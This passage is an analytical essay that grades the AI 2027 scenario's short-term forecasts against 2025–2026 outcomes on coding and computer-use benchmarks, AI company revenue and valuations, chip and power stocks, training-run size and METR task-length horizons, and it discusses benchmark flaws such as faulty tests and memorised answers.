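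On both tests, a score can come from one attempt per task or from several. With several, it depends on who chooses among the results. If the grader counts a problem as solved when any attempt passes, the score can greatly overstate how useful the agent is. A model that fixes a given bug half the time has a 99.6% chance of fixing it at least once in eight attempts, but its user wouldn't know which of the eight attempts to keep. In a stricter version, the agent makes several attempts in parallel, which takes more computing power than one, but it has to pick the best itself and submit only that one. AI 2027 doesn't specify which kind of score its forecasts refer to.

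### SWE-bench Verified under three rules

AI Futures Project called progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow". It measured progress from a baseline of 72% and counted 74.5%, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as the best result by mid-2025. That gain of 2.5 points was 19% of the 13 points AI 2027 predicted.

Other starting points give much better results. Aaron Staley, a commenter on wingspan's July 2025 post, listed scores for Anthropic's models with one attempt and with parallel attempts. The next table applies each rule to the same 85% forecast.

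| Rule | Start | Best by end of August 2025 | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's figures | 72% | 74.5% | 13 points | 2.5 points | 19% |
| Claude models, one attempt | 62.3% | 74.5% | 22.7 points | 12.2 points | 54% |
| Claude models, parallel attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 14.7 points | 9.9 points | 67% |

The 72% is probably the score of OpenAI's model o3. Epoch AI gives 71.7% for o3 in its analysis of a forecasting survey that people were already answering in December 2024, so the score was a few months old when AI 2027 came out. It may also have been too high. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 scored about 25% in OpenAI's own tests but at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's. That gap is a reason not to rely on one company's figure, though it doesn't show that o3's coding score was also too high.

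The 74.5% is slightly too low, because GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 74.9%. Using that score raises the share achieved from 19% to 22%.

The 62.3% is the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In a later discussion under the LessWrong post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), Staley pointed out that the best score on the benchmark's public leaderboard at publication was 65.4%. By July the best score there was about 75.2%, which gives a share of 50%, close to the 54% in the table. But both calculations leave out o3. If o3 could solve 71.7% of the problems in one attempt, then the 54% measures how quickly Anthropic caught up, and the best models overall improved much less.

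The parallel scores are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May. Staley doubted that such scores should count, because Anthropic hadn't disclosed how many attempts it used, so the computing could in principle have cost more than paying a human. The model that picked the best attempt might also have worked better on these 12 projects than elsewhere. The October post's author replied that the benchmark measures capability, not cost. That is fair as long as the starting and final scores use the same method. Measuring from the single-attempt 62.3% to the parallel 80.2% would give 79%, but part of that gain would come from the change of method.

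The starting point has so much influence because agents ended August far short of the target. They scored 74.5%, which is 10.5 points short regardless of the starting point. Lowering the start from 72% to 62.3% adds 9.7 points to both the predicted and actual gains, so the same August score represents a gain of 12.2 points out of a predicted 22.7, rather than 2.5 out of 13. The possible starting points span almost 10 points, which is most of the gain that AI Futures Project says it predicted.

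The dispute over the starting score matters less if the forecast is graded at the end of December instead of August. The best real score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. If AI 2027's score rises steadily over the 150 days from publication to the end of August, it passes 80.9% after 103 days from a 72% start and after 123 days from a 62.3% start. Real models took up to 272 days. The pace multiplier is therefore at least 0.38 or 0.45, respectively, compared with 0.19 or 0.54 at the end of August. A grader who needs one number should take it from the December range, which depends less on a starting score that AI 2027 never specified.

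### Why SWE-bench Verified stalled

The forecast of 85% was close to the trend at the time. Staley noted that successive Claude Sonnet models had scored 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May, all with one attempt. At that rate of about 3.5 points a month, the score would have reached roughly 83% by the end of August. Instead, the best single-attempt score rose by only about two points over the summer.

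Faults in the test are part of the explanation, and they mattered more as scores rose. In February 2026, after AI Futures Project had finished its grading, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

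The most common fault was that tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A model that fixes the bug correctly still fails if it uses another name. Other tests check for things the issue doesn't mention. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three because the original developers fixed all three at once.

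About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, just below AI 2027's forecast of 85%. An agent may score higher by guessing the right function name, so the last few points up to 85% measured something other than skill at fixing bugs.

Before the audit, Epoch AI doubted that faulty tests explained the slowdown, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5–10%. It also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. The audit makes faulty tests a more plausible cause than Epoch AI thought. However, it covered only problems that o3 had struggled with, so its 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

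OpenAI also found a problem that pushes scores up. The issues and their fixes are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, looking for things they could know only from memory. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, together worth about 6 points. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a setting that wasn't mentioned in the issue, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from a project's release notes.

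Bad tests lower a strong agent's score, while memorised answers raise a weak one's. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after concluding that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real gains in software development. Scores in 2025 clearly fell short of the forecast, but their slow growth is therefore only weak evidence that agents were improving slowly at programming. METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that agents can complete are better evidence of how fast they were improving.

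Agents eventually passed 85%. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* who tracks 53 of AI 2027's claims put the date 10 to 12 months after the mid-2025 target, based on companies' self-reported scores. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 88.6%, according to gentic.news (2026), a site that aggregates such results. Agents took 12 to 15 months to reach a score that they reach in five months in the story, so they improved at a little over a third of the story's speed. Given the audit, agents may also have earned some of the final points by recalling answers from memory.

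### OSWorld, a test that changed during the year

In its written assessment, AI Futures Project comments on SWE-bench Verified but not OSWorld, and refers readers to a spreadsheet for the full list of quantitative results. The omission makes the benchmark forecasts look worse than they were, because agents did much better on OSWorld, relative to the forecast.

In mid-July 2025, the best score was 45.2%, only 7 points above the 38% that AI 2027 gave for OpenAI's Operator. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4% on 29 September. Four days later, Simular's Agent S3, built on GPT-5, reached 70% by making ten attempts at each task and picking the best. Scores therefore passed the forecast level of 65% within six months of publication, compared with five months in the story, which is about 0.82 times the forecast pace. Counting only Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, and assuming steady progress in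 the story, gives about 0.73.

The best OSWorld score was 72.6% by December, so agents may have caught up with AI 2027's forecast after reaching its first milestone, 65%, a month late. The commenter who tracks 53 claims gives AI 2027's next OSWorld target as 80% in early 2026. If "early" means the end of April, by the same convention that puts mid-2025 at the end of August, a steady rise from 65% would have reached about 72.5% at the end of December.

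*Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Operator's score fell from 38% to 31% after the makers of OSWorld revised the test. Using 31% as the starting point raises Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of the predicted gain only slightly, from 87% to 89%, because Sonnet's score was close to the target.

AI 2027 made its forecast for the original OSWorld, but the scores of 61.4% and 70% come from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version that the benchmark's makers released in July 2025. Staley argued that the new version was easier, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to 35.8% on it. He estimated that the best agent of early October would have scored about 55.6% on the original, which he called a huge miss. The post's author pointed out that Operator scored 7 points lower on the new version, and Staley withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than the forecast. Because one model's score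 rose and another's fell, there is no fixed way to convert scores from one version to the other.

The July revision changed most of the task instructions and grading scripts, and the makers have changed about another 10% of the instructions since then. Epoch AI warns that repairing a task that nobody could complete raises scores even if the agents haven't improved. About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible when a site changes. In one, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and the grading script looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the page would make the task unsolvable.

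Epoch AI estimates that another 10% or so of the tasks have serious errors, with some scoring scripts too strict and others too lax. One task asks for hire cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the script also requires a pickup time of noon. Another asks the agent to zoom out a little because a spreadsheet's cells are too big, but the script accepts any smaller zoom level, even one that makes the spreadsheet unreadable.

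A high score is also weaker evidence that an agent can use a screen than it seems. Epoch AI found that agents can complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, and can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with Python scripts. Agents with tools for running code score considerably higher on the official leaderboard than those that only use the screen. This is only a partial flaw in testing for AI 2027's assistants, which order food and fill in budgets, because a user who wants expenses added up won't care whether the agent clicked or wrote a script. It matters more for websites and programs where the agent can't use commands or scripts instead.

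OSWorld-Verified now leaves little room for improvement. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed a best score of 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using only the screen and one attempt per task. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a harder successor with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

### Two verdicts from 2025

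How accurate the forecasts looked also depended on when people checked them. In mid-July, wingspan compared both forecasts with the scores at the time and judged AI 2027 to be behind schedule. Agents were 20 points short on OSWorld and 10 points short on SWE-bench Verified. wingspan guessed that they might need six months to reach the targets instead of three, and that stretching the whole scenario by the same factor would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. Lifland agreed that the results supported slightly longer timelines, but he thought wingspan relied too heavily on a few early data points to conclude that the scenario's dates were unlikely to hold.

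In early October, *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded nearly the opposite, that the predictions for August had come true in September, late "by weeks, not months". It cited Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 62% (rounded up) on OSWorld-Verified and 82% on SWE-bench Verified with parallel attempts. The author later added Agent S3's 70% on OSWorld.

The two posts disagree less about OSWorld than they seem to. Agents passed 65% six months after publication, as wingspan had guessed. That is twice as long as the forecast allowed if the deadline was the end of June, and a month late if it was the end of August. The October post was wrong about SWE-bench Verified. The 3 missing points mattered more than they appeared to because, as Staley pointed out, parallel scores had risen only 1.8 points in the four months since Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, agents would need almost seven more months to reach 85%.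 The commenter's later estimate of when they passed it suggests that this was about right.

Even a one-month delay is large for a forecast that covers only five months. In a reply to the October post, Cole Wyeth calculated that reality was 20–25% slower than the story even if agents had fully reached the targets in late September. The post's author accepted this and applied it to the rest of the story. Events set in January 2027, about 21 months after publication, would move to June 2027, about 26 months after. This assumes the slowdown stays constant, and the author wasn't sure that was the right approach.

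Wyeth also objected that these forecasts were easy. AI 2027 made them only about four months ahead, few people considered them radical, and even a committed sceptic would probably not have expected a much larger error. Another commenter said his technical expectations diverged from the story only at the start of 2027, when AI research in the story becomes largely automated. Wyeth seems right at least about SWE-bench Verified, because extending the Sonnet scores in a straight line would have given almost the same forecast.

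### The AI 2025 survey

When the October post came out, 421 people had already forecast the same scores in the AI 2025 survey. The post's author wanted such forecasts for comparison but didn't know of any. AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, ran the survey and recruited most of the respondents through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so the comparison isn't fully independent of AI 2027's authors.

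The survey respondents expected rapid AI progress, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They forecast the best scores at the end of 2025, four months after AI 2027's deadline.

| Question | Value shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
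| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Like AI 2027, the respondents overestimated how well agents would do on SWE-bench Verified, even though their forecasts allowed four more months for progress. Some expected quick gains because companies were training their models with this benchmark in mind. On OSWorld the respondents were too cautious, and AI 2027's forecast of 65% by August was closer. But Kokotajlo and colleagues knew that Operator had scored 38%, whereas the best score listed in the survey was 24.5%.

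Agents fell short of the median forecast on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which is also the only one that AI Futures Project discusses as a miss in its written assessment. A grader who had picked Cybench or OSWorld from the survey would have concluded that AI was moving faster than expected, which is a good reason not to treat SWE-bench Verified as typical of progress in 2025.

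The survey also supports Wyeth's objection. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them by then, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. Short-term benchmark scores evidently don't separate people who believe in a fast takeoff from people who don't.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The median respondent expected the three companies' combined annualized revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained the answer, compared with only 58% for revenue.

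Epoch AI considered two explanations for the low revenue forecasts besides poor forecasting. Respondents may have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year. But of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the full year. The $4.7 billion starting value was also out of date, because it used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecast's implied growth of 3.4 times to the newer figure gives about $22 billion, which is still far too low.

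Most of the error therefore came from underestimating growth. In a retrospective on Planned Obsolescence, one respondent said they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. People usually expect the opposite, that AI will do well on tests and disappoint in practice.

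## Scoring revenue, valuation and computing power

AI 2027 underestimated how much revenue the leading company would have by the end of 2025 and overestimated how quickly its valuation would rise. Its forecasts of chips and power were close. Its forecast for the largest training run was probably wrong, but companies keep those figures secret, so outsiders can't be sure.

### Revenue and valuation at the end of 2025

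A company with a run rate of $20 billion takes in about $1.7 billion a month. A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors last paid for its shares. OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, so its official valuation changes only when investors buy a new batch of shares. It can stay the same for months while revenue rises.

According to AI Futures Project, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October. The scenario had given that figure for June. The rise took six months instead of two, so by this simple measure OpenAI moved at about 0.33 of the scenario's speed.

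Lifland's score of 0.44, from Second Thoughts, is correct if the valuation in the story is dated to the end of June, 88 days after publication, and OpenAI's to around 20 October, about 200 days after publication. Both scores fit the same facts. Because the forecast covers such a short period, moving the assumed dates by a few weeks changes the score by a third.

The category score of 0.80 is the average of 1.16 for revenue and 0.44. Using 0.33 instead of 0.44 would lower it to about 0.75. The revenue score is also less exact than it looks. OpenAI's run rate was roughly $20 billion, compared with the forecast of $18 billion, but it could have been $19 billion, which gives a multiplier of 1.07, or $21 billion, which gives 1.19.

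The valuation score also depends heavily on the cutoff date. The authors told a reader that their cutoff was exactly the end of 2025, when OpenAI's official valuation was still $500 billion. Its next funding round brought in $110 billion and raised the valuation by 68% to $840 billion, according to PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026). A reader who commented on the grading, citing Reuters, dated that round to 27 February 2026.

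In the story, OpenBrain's valuation doubles from $500 billion in June 2025 to $1 trillion in April 2026. At a constant growth rate, it passes $840 billion at the end of January, 301 days after publication. OpenAI took 330 days to reach that valuation, which gives a multiplier of about 0.91. A single funding round would therefore have roughly doubled the score if the authors had waited two more months. If the $840 billion includes the newly invested cash, as valuations quoted after a round usually do, about a third of the increase is that cash.

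The grades also depend on which company is compared with OpenBrain. AI Futures Project used OpenAI for both the revenue and valuation forecasts, but Anthropic's figures would have fallen short of both. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a revenue run rate of $14 billion and a valuation of $380 billion, well below OpenBrain's figures in the story two months earlier. Google could not have been graded on valuation, because Dean's figures for a leader like Google or Meta cover only its AI business, as if it were a separate company, and that business has no share price.

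AI 2027 also predicted, in a footnote, that AI companies' revenues would triple over 2025, which was too low. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and a year later OpenAI alone had more than three times that.

### Revenue and valuation in 2026

AI Futures Project gives the scenario's end-of-2026 figures for the leading company as $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation. Lifland later noticed that the scenario actually shows a valuation of $3 trillion for December 2026, so there are two possible valuation targets.

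The evidence for 2026 varies in quality. The table's February and March figures come from the reader's comment that cites Reuters, and the later figures come from coverage of Anthropic's stock-market filing.

| Company | Figure | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Run rate above $25 billion | End of February 2026 | Press report that Reuters could not verify |
| OpenAI | Valuation of $840 billion | 27 February 2026 | Funding round |
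| Anthropic | Run rate of $14 billion | 12 February 2026 | Company announcement |
| Anthropic | Run rate of about $19 billion | By mid-March 2026 | Press report |
| Anthropic | Revenue of $16.3 billion | January to June 2026 | Stock-market filing |
| Anthropic | Valuation of about $1.5 trillion | Late October 2026 | Press report citing unnamed investors |

Anthropic's filing is the strongest evidence, because a company is legally liable for false statements in it. Anthropic published it on 26 October 2026 as a step towards selling shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the filing gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June. A confidential filing doesn't make a company's accounts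 public.

Anthropic's half-year revenue gives a rough idea of its run rate, since it works out to an average of $32.6 billion a year. The run rate was $14 billion in mid-February, so it can hardly have been higher at the start of January. If it had risen in a straight line from $14 billion, it would have had to reach about $51 billion by the end of June to produce that average. The final figure would be higher if the starting point was lower or growth sped up, and lower if growth slowed down.

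The story's run rate reaches $51 billion in early December 2026. On this estimate, Anthropic reached that rate about five months earlier, which gives a pace multiplier of about 1.35. Dean's separate forecast of $45 billion in 2026 revenue also looks too low. If Anthropic's run rate stayed at $51 billion from July to December, its revenue for the year would still be about $42 billion.

This comparison slightly favors the forecast, though, because it switches companies. Using OpenAI for 2025 and Anthropic for 2026 gives the forecast two chances to come true. The scenario allows this, since OpenBrain is whichever company leads, but the same company should then stand in for OpenBrain on every measure, including valuation, where Anthropic fits the forecast less well.

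The filing doesn't give a valuation because it leaves the share price and the number of shares blank. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), carrying Reuters' reporting, says some current and prospective investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. In the story, OpenBrain would be worth between $2.1 trillion and $2.4 trillion by then, depending on which December target is right.

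At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's multiplier is between 0.82 and 0.85. At $2 trillion a week earlier, it would have been between 0.94 and 1. The investors lowered their estimates after Anthropic disclosed some of its finances, during a wider sell-off of technology stocks driven partly by higher borrowing costs. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, hadn't become less capable in the meantime, so a drop like this reflects investors' expectations and borrowing costs more than the pace of AI.

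*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. Most of this loss comes from bonds that their holders can exchange for Anthropic shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the bonds, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss. The loss is therefore largely a side effect of the rising valuation, and doesn't mean that the company spent about six times what it earned.

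Official valuations lag behind events, but the alternatives have problems too. In a discussion on Second Thoughts in the first half of 2026, Lifland judged valuations to be about on trend. He was willing to use private-market prices, which put both OpenAI and Anthropic slightly above $1 trillion, the story's figure for April. A reader preferred official valuations, which put OpenAI at $852 billion. The two figures are only a couple of months apart in the story, so the choice between them hardly affects the score.

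### Chips and power

The AI Futures Project concluded that growth in computing power was mostly on pace with the scenario, except for the largest training run. Later estimates broadly agree, although the scenario and its supplement give different targets for the leading company.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a network of datacenters with 2.5 million H100-equivalents drawing 2 GW of power in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own disclosures, that the company had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, almost exactly the amount forecast. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and the whole 90% range, 1.25 to 2.19 million, is below the forecast.

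OpenAI could match the power forecast and still miss the chip forecast because its chips were less efficient than AI 2027 assumed. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, uses 800 watts, including the datacenter's overheads, for each H100's worth of computing. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI needed about 1,090 watts, slightly more than the 1,000 watts that Dean gave as the world average for 2024. The two results aren't fully independent, since power disclosures are one of the main inputs to Epoch AI's chip estimates.

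Dean's supplement gives the leading company a lower target. While OpenBrain trains Agent-1, from July 2025 to February 2026, it uses 9% of a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents, which is about 1.6 million. Another of Dean's tables has the leader using an average of 1 million during 2025 and 4 million during 2026, which suggests about 2 million at the turn of the year. With the 3.4-fold yearly growth that Dean forecast for the leader, OpenAI's 1.74 million gives three different multipliers:

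| Target for the end of 2025 | Where it comes from | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | Scenario footnote | 0.6 |
| 2 million | Dean's yearly averages | 0.85 |
| 1.6 million | Dean's table of training runs | 1.1 |

The forecast for growth in the leading company's computing power was, if anything, too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, from 386,000 H100-equivalents. Dean's forecast started higher, at 460,000, so part of the faster growth only made up for the lower starting point.

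Google DeepMind is the only company whose estimated range reaches the scenario's 2.5 million. Epoch AI's central estimate for it is 1.58 million, but the number could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company. Anthropic had about 1.19 million. In the scenario, OpenBrain is building the biggest datacenters in the world, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have had about the same amount of computing power.

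The meaning of "used by OpenAI" is also open to dispute. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that it is debatable whether the chips serving those customers should count towards the developer's total. Both developers also rent nearly all of their computing power. This makes it hard to grade the scenario's claim that OpenBrain had spent $100 billion on its datacenters, because much of the corresponding spending is in other companies' accounts.

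The world's stock of AI chips seems to have grown faster than Dean expected. He forecast that it would slightly more than double during 2025, from 8.5 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled. If Dean's starting figure was right, tripling would give 25.5 million by December, a level he didn't expect until about June 2026.

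OpenAI's computing costs in 2025 were also close to the higher of Dean's two figures, $16 billion. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which would therefore be about $17 billion. The 2026 commitment is well above both of Dean's figures for that year, $40 billion and $30 billion.

Some of these forecasts were fairly safe. When Dean predicted $400 billion in worldwide spending on AI datacenters for 2025, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had already announced a combined $320 billion for AI that year, and he used those announcements in his projections. Companies can change their plans, but the forecast mostly required the four largest buyers to follow theirs. Safe forecasts like this are one reason to be wary of the average, since seven of the 15 predictions concern computing.

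### The largest training run

Of the story's two large training runs, Agent-0's 10^27 FLOP and Agent-1's 4 × 10^27, only the first was due to finish in 2025. The Agent-1 figure follows from Dean's other assumptions. OpenBrain has 1.62 million H100-equivalents during the run and uses 40% of them, or 648,000, for training. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but in practice achieves about 30% of that. Over eight months, or about 2.1 × 10^7 seconds, this gives:

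648,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 2.1 × 10^7 ≈ 4 × 10^27 FLOP

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025, before the scenario came out. Dean estimated that OpenAI's one large pre-training run of 2024 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Pre-training is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If that run produced GPT-4.5, as its timing suggests, Agent-0 needed about three times as much computing power and Agent-1 about 13 times as much.

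OpenAI's later releases fit this guess. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are continuations of the model behind GPT-4o, as AI Futures Project thinks likely, OpenAI didn't need a giant new pre-training run to make them. AI Futures Project quotes an outside analysis claiming that OpenAI hadn't completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a widely released new model since GPT-4o. But this evidence covers only OpenAI, while the guess is about all companies. AI Futures Project says its uncertainty is "extremely wide" and that the secrecy around training makes a larger run hard to rule out.

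By December, OpenAI had slightly more H100-equivalents than Dean's calculation for Agent-1 requires, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain the missing run. The weaker assumption is that OpenBrain would put 40% of them into a single model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about equally between serving customers and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing, and that was divided among several models. Dean had estimated that experiments took 4% of the total in 2024 and training took 40%.

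What counts as one run is also unclear. Dean expected half of the leader's training compute in 2025 to go to post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns to follow instructions. If a company keeps training an old model for a year and releases a new version every few months, a grader could count each version separately or add up all the computing that went into the latest one. The second method might put a model above GPT-4.5 even if no single run was larger than GPT-4.5's.

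This uncertainty makes the range of possible pace-multiplier scores very wide. The score would be about zero if GPT-4.5 was still the largest run at the end of 2025, since no progress would have occurred since publication, and about one if a company was secretly on course to finish a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026. AI Futures Project had to choose a value between them without much evidence, so any average that includes this prediction is uncertain too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) dropped the late-2025 compute predictions from its evaluation.

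If the best guess is right, AI 2027's forecast for the size of training runs was wrong, but at least part of the improvement those runs were supposed to produce arrived anyway. The models of late 2025 were much better than GPT-4 at programming and using computers, without the fifty-fold increase in training compute that the story gives Agent-0. Companies must have found much of the improvement elsewhere, for instance in post-training and better algorithms. The miss is therefore weaker evidence about the pace of AI than it might seem.

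### What the revenue shows about agents

Dean expected revenue to keep growing exponentially through 2027 because agents would attract customers willing to pay high prices. The leading company's main product would change from an online chatbot to a "drop-in remote worker". Dean cites work by FutureSearch, which looked at which types of agent would be in demand and what they would cost, and sketched how OpenBrain might reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027.

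In 2025, OpenAI passed the revenue forecast mostly without agents. Dean predicted that the leading company's total revenue would be $14 billion, and OpenAI ended up expecting a tenth of that amount, $1.4 billion, from agents. Chat subscriptions were a much larger business. The Information counted 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT and used it weekly, and at the standard price of $20 a month they would bring in $8.4 billion a year. Anthropic's Claude Code, the clearest commercial success among agents that year, had a run rate of $500 million in September.

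These categories overlap, because a ChatGPT subscription includes agents as well as chat. Someone may pay $200 a month mainly for research and coding agents, and OpenAI could still record the payment as an ordinary subscription. But this would change the conclusion only if agents were a large part of why people subscribed, which is unlikely for 2025 given ChatGPT agent's small and shrinking audience.

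The revenue forecast therefore scores well for its number but much lower for its explanation. The number would have been just as accurate if agents had failed completely and chatbots had sold well. This matters for later predictions because the story's revenue after 2025 depends increasingly on AI that can do a worker's job.

Kokotajlo replied on Second Thoughts to the complaint that most of the 65% score came from benchmarks and datacenters. He argued that revenue is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities", and he is right that it is harder to fool customers than to game a benchmark. Second Thoughts answered that revenue shows both that AI is useful and that companies struggle to fit it into their work. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of around $60 billion by then, which is enormous for such a young technology but small compared with what AI as capable as its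 benchmark scores imply ought to earn.

Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI ability. Lifland and colleagues, who now use revenue as one way to forecast timelines, point out that it depends on how much computing power a company devotes to customers and how much profit the company makes on that computing power. A company could raise revenue for a while by moving chips from research to serving customers, but this would slow the research that the scenario is about.

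Agents probably contributed more to Anthropic's growth in 2026, since coding is one of its main businesses, but the filing's customer figures don't prove it. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September. At that minimum, 250 companies would account for $25 million, a tiny part of its revenue. A large company could also spend $100,000 a year on chat accounts for a few hundred employees without using any agents.

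## Scoring the length of coding tasks AI can do

AI 2027's forecast of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, is the one most closely tied to its claim that AI will soon automate coding. AI Futures Project found that AI progressed in 2025 at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in a faulty graph they had shared with readers. Both scores are based on benchmark tasks, and agents inside AI companies do much worse on real work.

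### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow person doesn't distort much. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve is logistic, which means that the chance of success falls smoothly from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones. It can be written as:

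chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%), and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/b), so if b is 1, it is a quarter of h.

AI 2027's forecast is for the 80% horizon, which can grow much more slowly than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a few months later. The 50% horizon had more than doubled, while the 80% horizon had grown by two minutes.

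A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to the code, so an employee who knows a project well may do a "two-hour" task far more quickly.

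Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the results depend on a very small and biased sample of people, and that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. These are good reasons not to read a horizon as the length of job an AI could take over from an employee, but they matter less for a pace multiplier. If METR's times are all twice as long as they should be, the forecast and the outcome are wrong by the same factor, and the pace doesn't change. Errors that grow with the length of the task would matter more, and METR has little data on long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that METR estimated the length of the others.

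The AI 2027 team knows that the measure has flaws, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) still calls it the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. One advantage is that it has no maximum score, because METR can in principle always add longer tasks, whereas scores on SWE-bench Verified can't exceed 100%. Forecasters can also use it to name a horizon at which AI could replace programmers and estimate when the trend will reach it. Choosing that horizon is a matter of judgement, though. Kokotajlo lowered his from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

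### Why the predicted curve bends upward

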